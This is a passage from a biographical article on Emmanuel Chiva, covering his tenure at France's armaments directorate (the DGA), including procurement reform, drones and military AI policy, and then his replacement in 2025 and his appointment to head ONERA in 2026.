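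The payments were a weak answer because they were largely for old orders, and a company that had hired people and bought machines for the war economy needed new orders. The forecast was also wrong. At another Assemblée nationale hearing on 22 October (*Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Emmanuel Chiva*, 2025), Chiva said that orders over the summer had been level with those of 2024, not ahead.

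By then the DGA had committed €12.9 billion of its €44 billion target for 2025. About half of the target depended on a new aircraft carrier and the next generation of missile submarines, and the government had not yet decided on the carrier. Without those two contracts the target was roughly €22 billion, and the DGA had a little over two months to sign the remaining €9 billion. Chiva also told deputies that annual orders had tripled since 2020, from €13 billion to €44 billion, but he was comparing actual orders with a target.

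In June Chiva said that the DGA was giving priority to fields that bring work to smaller firms, such as cybersecurity and maintenance. But about 80% of its contracts went to the large groups, and it had needed to place orders with them to make up for the late budget. In October he said he did not deny that the money was slow to reach their subcontractors. Small firms also suffered when the ministry paid late. The deputy Sébastien Saint-Pasteur put the bills that the ministry had carried over from 2024 at nearly €8 billion. Chiva had pointed out in June that the state pays interest on late payments, but interest does little to help a firm pay wages while it waits for the money.

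By Chiva's own figures, the manufacturers' complaint was fair in the first half of 2025. The late budget explains much of the delay, and the DGA could do little about that except keep negotiations going, which Chiva said it did.

### Impulsion

Chiva presented his plan for the DGA, later called Impulsion, in January 2023. He insisted that he was transforming the organisation, not reforming it, because in his view one reforms something that does not work.

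The DGA's *Vision stratégique du Délégué général pour l'armement* (2023) set out the aims of making the agency simpler and quicker, sharing risks with the defence staff and taking a larger part in engineering. Manufacturers were increasingly developing their own components, so Chiva wanted the DGA's 4,500 technical specialists to make sure that these worked together across programmes as well as within them. One company's radar, for example, had to be able to pass a target to another company's missile.

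Chiva also reorganised the DGA. A new defence industry directorate took charge of suppliers' economic security, their performance and the long-term direction of each sector. It later placed an attaché in every region to help local firms work with the ministry. The operations directorate gained responsibility for digital systems and a say in maintenance, so that the DGA could negotiate a weapon's maintenance costs when buying it. Chiva also created a unit to study future threats and a "reactive acquisition force" for urgent purchases, with a limit of three years from request to delivery for the most complex systems.

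The DGA tried out this organisation during 2023, before the legal texts were ready, and launched it formally in early 2024. A new management team followed in March 2025.

The urgent purchases are the best evidence that procurement changed. The DGA received a request for drones for Ukraine on 23 June 2023 and signed the contracts by the end of July, and the drones arrived before September. It also simplified the requirements for medical vehicles, which allowed it to obtain them within a year at half the price. In October 2025 the acquisition force had forty cases open, and Chiva said it had signed some contracts in less than a month.

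The reform's effect on ordinary programmes is harder to judge. The DGA and the forces cut the requirements for new long-range binoculars from 600 to 100, and those for a military bridging system from 750 to 450. A lighter delivery procedure for the Mistral missile saved 150 to 300 hours a year, which is not much for a weapon in mass production. In May 2023 Chiva asked his staff for monthly indicators on simplification. At the later hearings he gave deputies examples like these, but no average time from request to delivery before and after the reform.

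Chiva did not want the forces to buy more for themselves. In June 2025 the deputy Catherine Hervieu raised a parliamentary proposal to give each of the three services €100 million a year to spend independently, partly so that they could buy drones faster. Chiva replied that purchases had to fit together and that ensuring this was the DGA's job. He had himself depended on the DGA to place the large orders when he was at the innovation agency.

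The need for speed also made Chiva more open to foreign suppliers. He had accepted Israeli components in French robots in 2020, but in his last years at the agency he had spoken mostly about keeping technology French. In June 2025 he told the Assemblée nationale that France had long believed it could make everything, because the nuclear deterrent had given it an outsized arms industry that only exports could sustain. He said it now had to accept that partners sometimes had better products. The ministry chose GlobalEye, a Swedish radar aircraft, and by October the DGA was studying an Indian rocket launcher, Pinaka, in case two French consortia could not deliver one in time.

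### Drones

In October 2022 Chiva defended the Eurodrone, a large surveillance drone that France is developing with Germany, Italy and Spain, against criticism of its American bombs. By 2025 the chief of the defence staff had written to his foreign counterparts to question the drone's military value, because the partners had designed it for airspace where nobody would shoot at it. Chiva said that year that the partners might adapt it.

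The war in Ukraine had made the price of a drone matter as much as its performance, because armies there were losing so many. In June 2025 the DGA signed grants with five firms, from the established aircraft maker Daher to much smaller companies, for cheap long-endurance drones that should fly in 2026. Chiva also looked to car manufacturers and other civilian industries that knew how to produce cheaply in large numbers.

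Through a "drone pact" with manufacturers, the DGA tried to concentrate on what civilian drones lacked, mainly a military payload and jam-resistant radio links. It could buy the aircraft themselves off the shelf. Chiva also promoted drones that met the certification standard but had not gone through certification, so the forces could fly them on operations, under certain conditions, without the DGA's usual authorisation.

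He spoke several times about swarms of drones acting together. In October 2023 he confirmed that the DGA was working on Tamos, a project that combined drones with loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking. Two years later he described early trials of swarms and electromagnetic weapons against hostile swarms.

### Artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons

Chiva said almost nothing about AI at his first hearing as head of the DGA. In the OpexNews interview that winter he named quantum technology as the innovation that would bring a real revolution, especially in sensors and secure communications. The 2023 strategic vision, however, listed military AI and autonomous systems among possible breakthroughs, alongside directed-energy weapons, very fast missiles and quantum technology.

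Chiva's fullest statement on AI came in May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The deputy Lysiane Métayer reminded him that he had called for a national effort on AI in 2019, and asked whether France was now sovereign in the field. He replied that researchers had known the technology since the 1950s, and that the combination of data, algorithms and computing power now made it work. He said it would be in all the ministry's systems, including weapons. He cited ARTEMIS.IA, a data-processing platform begun while he was at the agency and recently used in health and intelligence. He said the ministry's sovereign approach had kept France from falling behind, but he did not compare French systems with American or Chinese ones, so deputies had little means of checking this claim.

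At the same hearing he called ChatGPT's abilities impressive and worrying. He had told deputies that the new law would "industrialise" online influence operations. When Saintoul said the phrase made him uneasy, Chiva withdrew it as clumsy and said he meant defences against deepfakes and other manipulation.

Chiva spoke briefly about autonomous weapons, telling the Assemblée nationale that the ministry's ethics committee had set limits and that "we" complied with them scrupulously. In 2021 the committee had rejected lethal weapons that act entirely outside human control but accepted some autonomous functions under human command. Chiva was repeating existing ministry policy, but he said more than he had in 2020, when he left a question about armed swarms largely unanswered.

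He did not return to those limits in the public hearings of October 2023, June 2025 or October 2025, although he discussed swarms and loitering munitions at length. The omission matters because a munition that loses contact with its operator through jamming must either give up the attack or continue on its own, and the second option appeals to an army whose radio links keep failing. Chiva's public answer was to strengthen the links. He did not say publicly what a French munition should do if they still failed, though he may have discussed it behind closed doors.

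### The DGA and AMIAD

In October 2023 Chiva announced that the ministry would speed up its work on AI, and expected the DGA's information-technology centre at Bruz to play an important part. In 2024 Lecornu created a separate agency for this work, the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD), and placed it under his authority. AMIAD operated alongside the DGA and the innovation agency, which had coordinated AI policy since 2019.

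The deputy Frank Giletti complained in June 2025 that outsiders could no longer tell who did what. He listed the DGA, the innovation agency, AMIAD and a digital commissariat that the ministry was about to set up. Chiva admitted that the arrangement could look confusing, and described AMIAD as the ministry's "conductor" for AI, the word he had once used for his own agency. AMIAD organised research and could also produce systems. Its laboratory was on the École polytechnique campus, and its production centre was on the DGA's site at Bruz and relied on DGA staff.

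AMIAD led on AI, while the DGA provided people and premises and continued to buy the weapons and vehicles that would carry the software. Chiva called this rationalisation, but did not say which of the two would decide whether an algorithm was fit to go into a weapon.

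## Removal from the DGA and appointment to ONERA, 2025–2026

On 22 October 2025, less than four weeks before leaving the DGA, Chiva appeared before the Assemblée nationale's defence committee to discuss the 2026 budget. He began by welcoming "a form of national unity" on defence.

The news that Chiva was about to leave the DGA came from La Tribune on 7 November, according to *A New Head for the French Armaments Directorate* (Tran, 2025). The magazine Challenges, which called the change a clap of thunder in the small world of defence, soon named Patrick Pailloux as his successor, subject to cabinet approval. The cabinet approved the appointment on 10 November, and Pailloux took over on the 17th.

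Chiva posted a farewell message on the day of the cabinet meeting. He wrote that he was leaving "proud of the path taken" and confident in the future, and he thanked the DGA, the armed forces and the defence industry.

Chiva had held the post for three years and three and a half months. His two predecessors had stayed for eight and five years, according to the deputy Aurélien Saintoul. Chiva left eight months after the government had given him a new management team, with five years of the programming law still to run.

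### Why the government replaced him

Tran gives four explanations, which do not exclude one another. Each comes from an unnamed source or from press reports that Tran does not identify.

One possible explanation is pressure from manufacturers. An unnamed source told Tran that industry had probably made it clear that it was time for a change at the top. According to press reports, Chiva had annoyed the large contractors by demanding faster production when new orders had come slowly. But a company that wants a new head of the DGA still needs someone in government to agree. A defence analyst, also unnamed, suggested to Tran that manufacturers could meet generals, and that the minister's private office might have talked to them unofficially about who should run the directorate.

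Other press reports pointed to friction inside the DGA, where Chiva had irritated staff by trying to rejuvenate the organisation and appointing young people to posts in France and abroad. The analyst said the DGA's engineers expected respect and knew how to assert themselves. Military engineers made up about a fifth of its 10,200 staff. Under the uniform dress code, the head of the DGA ranks as a five-star general. Chiva, a civilian from the software business, had held that rank for three years.

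Pailloux was an odd choice, however, if the government wanted to calm the engineers. The ministry's statement on his appointment describes him as a former engineer-general of mines, a different state corps from the armament engineers. AASSDN, an association of former French intelligence personnel, reproduced the statement in *Patrick Pailloux nommé à la tête de la DGA* (2025). Pailloux started at France Télécom, installing the first regional fibre-optic networks around Paris, and worked on the defence ministry's information systems from 1995 to 2003. He became the first director general of ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, in 2009 and technical director of the DGSE, the foreign intelligence service, in 2014. Unlike Chiva in 2022, he had spent most of his career working for the state, but not in weapons programmes.

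The third explanation is that Pailloux, according to press reports, had been looking for a senior post. He had run the armed forces minister's private office since July 2023, first for Sébastien Lecornu and then for Catherine Vautrin, who took over the ministry on 12 October 2025 after Lecornu became prime minister. Vautrin proposed him for the DGA less than a month later.

Lecornu had proposed Chiva in 2022, and Pailloux had worked for Lecornu for more than two years, so the change does not fit the pattern of a new minister removing her predecessor's people. As prime minister, Lecornu presumably knew of the change and accepted it.

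Pailloux's position also connects this account with the one about industry, because he ran the private office that might have sounded out the manufacturers. No public evidence shows that such conversations took place. If they did, the manufacturers' wish for a change and Pailloux's wish for a post would have reached the minister through the same few people.

The last account is about timing more than cause. The analyst said that people had been talking about Chiva's departure since the beginning of 2025 and expected it in the autumn. Tran called the departure largely unexpected, so the talk had evidently not spread widely. In public, the ministry acted as if he would stay. Ministère des Armées' *Renouvellement du comité exécutif de la Direction Générale de l'Armement* (2025), a statement on the appointments of 5 March, presented a new deputy head and three new directors as a team under Chiva's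 authority and described a new stage for the DGA. This is consistent with the analyst's account, because a ministry has to fill senior posts whatever it thinks of the person at the top.

If the analyst's dates are right, the complaints about late orders that companies took to deputies in June 2025 cannot have started the talk, although they may have strengthened it. But the companies had been complaining about thin order books well before then.

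The analyst also called the job difficult and the pressure enormous and constant. The chiefs of staff wanted equipment "yesterday" for present conflicts, while the DGA was planning for those of the next ten years or more. Politicians pressed it to buy quickly without knowing whether the finance ministry would release the money in time. Any head of the DGA would have made enemies in 2025, so it is hard to tell how much of the discontent was about Chiva and how much about the budget.

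Of the four accounts, the public record best supports the one about Pailloux, because his posts and their dates are official. But that account explains only why he needed a job, not why the government gave him Chiva's. The most likely explanation is a combination of accounts, in which a well-placed candidate became available when few influential people had a reason to defend Chiva. This is a guess based on the dates and anonymous remarks, and the government has neither confirmed nor corrected it.

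### The question in parliament

Saintoul, a member of the left-wing party La France insoumise, had been one of Chiva's more persistent critics. In *Changement de direction à la DGA*, a written question published on 18 November, the day after the handover, Saintoul (2025) asked Vautrin for the real and precise reasons for what he called a *véritable limogeage* (an outright sacking). He noted that the previous two heads had served longer terms, that Chiva had helped to design the 2024–2030 programming law, which the government was then updating, and that the DGA still had several major projects under way.

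The government replied eight weeks later, on 13 January 2026, in two sentences. It said that the president had appointed Pailloux on the minister's proposal, and it praised Chiva for transforming the DGA and for supporting the defence industry to speed up rearmament. It gave no reason for replacing Chiva and neither accepted nor disputed the word "sacking".

The ministry had used similar terms in November, when it also credited him with building a "community of destiny" with the armed forces. Officials thus praised his work with the DGA and with industry, the two areas where Tran's sources said there was trouble. Ministers thank almost everyone who leaves a post of this rank, so the tribute is weak evidence that they were satisfied with him. His next appointment is better evidence that they still had some confidence in him.

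### ONERA

The government made Chiva chairman and chief executive of ONERA from 18 March 2026, four months after he left the DGA. In *France Appoints New Onera Boss Emmanuel Chiva*, Dubois linked Chiva's military background to the centre's renewed focus on defence.

Chiva moved from the DGA, which buys weapons, to ONERA, a much smaller organisation that does the research behind them. The Constituent Assembly created ONERA by a unanimous vote on 3 May 1946 to restart French aeronautical research after the war, and the state added space to its field in 1961. It has about 2,200 staff and is headquartered at Palaiseau, south of Paris. Its 2025 budget was €312 million, according to Theatrum Belli's *ONERA : 80 années d'excellence au service de notre souveraineté militaire*. That is less than 1% of the value of the orders the DGA had aimed to place that year.

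From 1985, for example, ONERA tested the Rafale fighter in its large wind tunnels, blowing air over a model and measuring the forces on it. Engineers studied how the aircraft manoeuvred, how air entered its engines and how it behaved with weapons under its wings. They also checked the path of missiles and guided bombs as they separated from the aircraft, since a weapon that tumbles in the airflow can hit the plane. ONERA's centre at Modane, in the Alps, ran more than 160 test campaigns for the Rafale, not counting those for export versions.

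More than half of ONERA's budget comes from commercial contracts. In January 2024, for example, the engine maker Safran signed a four-year agreement for wind-tunnel tests, notably for an "open fan" engine, which has a large fan with no casing and should burn less fuel. ONERA cited the deal as a sign of a structural rise in orders.

Chiva therefore depends on some of the companies he once pressed for faster deliveries. ONERA's *Board of Directors* lists one executive each from Safran, Thales, Airbus and Dassault Aviation on the board under his predecessor, Bruno Sainjon. Two of the eight state representatives came from the DGA and one from the Defence Innovation Agency.

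Those two bodies also supervise ONERA on the ministry's behalf. Chiva has led both, so he knows better than most how they judge a research proposal and how long they take to pay for it. He now has to put ONERA's case to former colleagues and to the directorate that Pailloux took over in November. Whether his familiarity with the supervisors helps will depend partly on how he got on with the DGA's staff, which is unclear from the accounts of his removal.

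The move had a precedent. ONERA's *Bruno Sainjon* (2014) records that Sainjon was the DGA's director of operations when the government chose him to run the centre. He took office on 2 June 2014 and stayed for more than eleven years. Chiva, however, had headed the DGA, so he moved from supervising ONERA to running it.

Chiva presided over ONERA's eightieth anniversary celebration in Paris on 5 May 2026, seven weeks into the job, and gave a special award to Sainjon. He spoke about what the armed forces and industry needed from aerospace research, and named nuclear deterrence, combat aircraft, intelligence, access to space and the decarbonisation of civil aviation among the priorities. Four of the five are wholly or partly military, which fits Dubois's reading of the appointment. But the list was hardly a personal programme, since Chiva presented these as fields that the forces and industry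 had identified, and a new chief executive whose organisation earns half its income from customers could not easily have left any of them out.

Pailloux has since appeared as head of the DGA before the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale, where he presented the work of the directorate's 10,500 staff. Some outdated online biographies still list Chiva in the post. The claim that Chiva had launched thirteen companies has also persisted, and Tran repeated it in November 2025.

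### Artificial intelligence at ONERA

Artificial intelligence is part of several fields that Chiva named in the anniversary speech, although Theatrum Belli's account does not list it as a separate priority. ONERA was already working on AI when he arrived.

Sainjon had opened an AI laboratory, AILab, at the École polytechnique on 2 November 2023. ONERA (2023) described it as "without walls", meaning it links researchers across the centre instead of gathering them in one building. It has more than a hundred engineers and researchers from ONERA's seven departments. Some study AI methods in general, or use them alongside large physical simulations. Others work on perception, decision-making, autonomous systems and how people interact with AI. The laboratory also studies "trusted" AI, which broadly means systems whose behaviour engineers can check and rely on, and "frugal" AI, which needs less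 computing power and energy.

This is closer to Chiva's training than anything he had managed since MASA, where his division simulated how soldiers choose their actions. A similar problem arises at ONERA with real aircraft.

The clearest case is GARUDA, a project on autonomous combat aircraft that work together. The European Commission selected it for European Defence Fund money in 2025, before Chiva arrived at ONERA. ONERA coordinates the nine-member group, which also includes six small firms and two medium-sized ones. According to ONERA (2025), the project aims to lay the architectural foundations for future collaborative combat drones, with a modular platform. The group's make-up would suit Chiva, who had spent four years at the innovation agency looking for small suppliers.

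The project also brings him back to the question of what a weapon should do once it loses contact with its operator, which he had publicly left open at the DGA. An aircraft that works with others has to share out tasks and react to losses, and its designers must decide in advance which of those actions it can take without a person. The ministry sets the rules on this, but ONERA's researchers will have considerable influence over which rules are technically possible, because an instruction to break off an attack in doubtful cases is of little use if the machine cannot identify them.

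Quantum technology, for which Chiva had high hopes in his first year at the DGA, is another link between him and ONERA. ONERA reported that, while many people talked about quantum technology and AI, it had delivered two operational pieces of equipment in 2024. One was a gravimeter, which measures tiny variations in gravity. Credit for both belongs to Sainjon's team.

### Honours

On 14 July 2019, less than a year after he opened the innovation agency, Chiva became a Knight of the Legion of Honour, the lowest rank of France's highest order. He received the Aeronautical Medal on 2 January 2023, five months into his time at the DGA. He also holds the medal for voluntary military service, which France gives to reservists.
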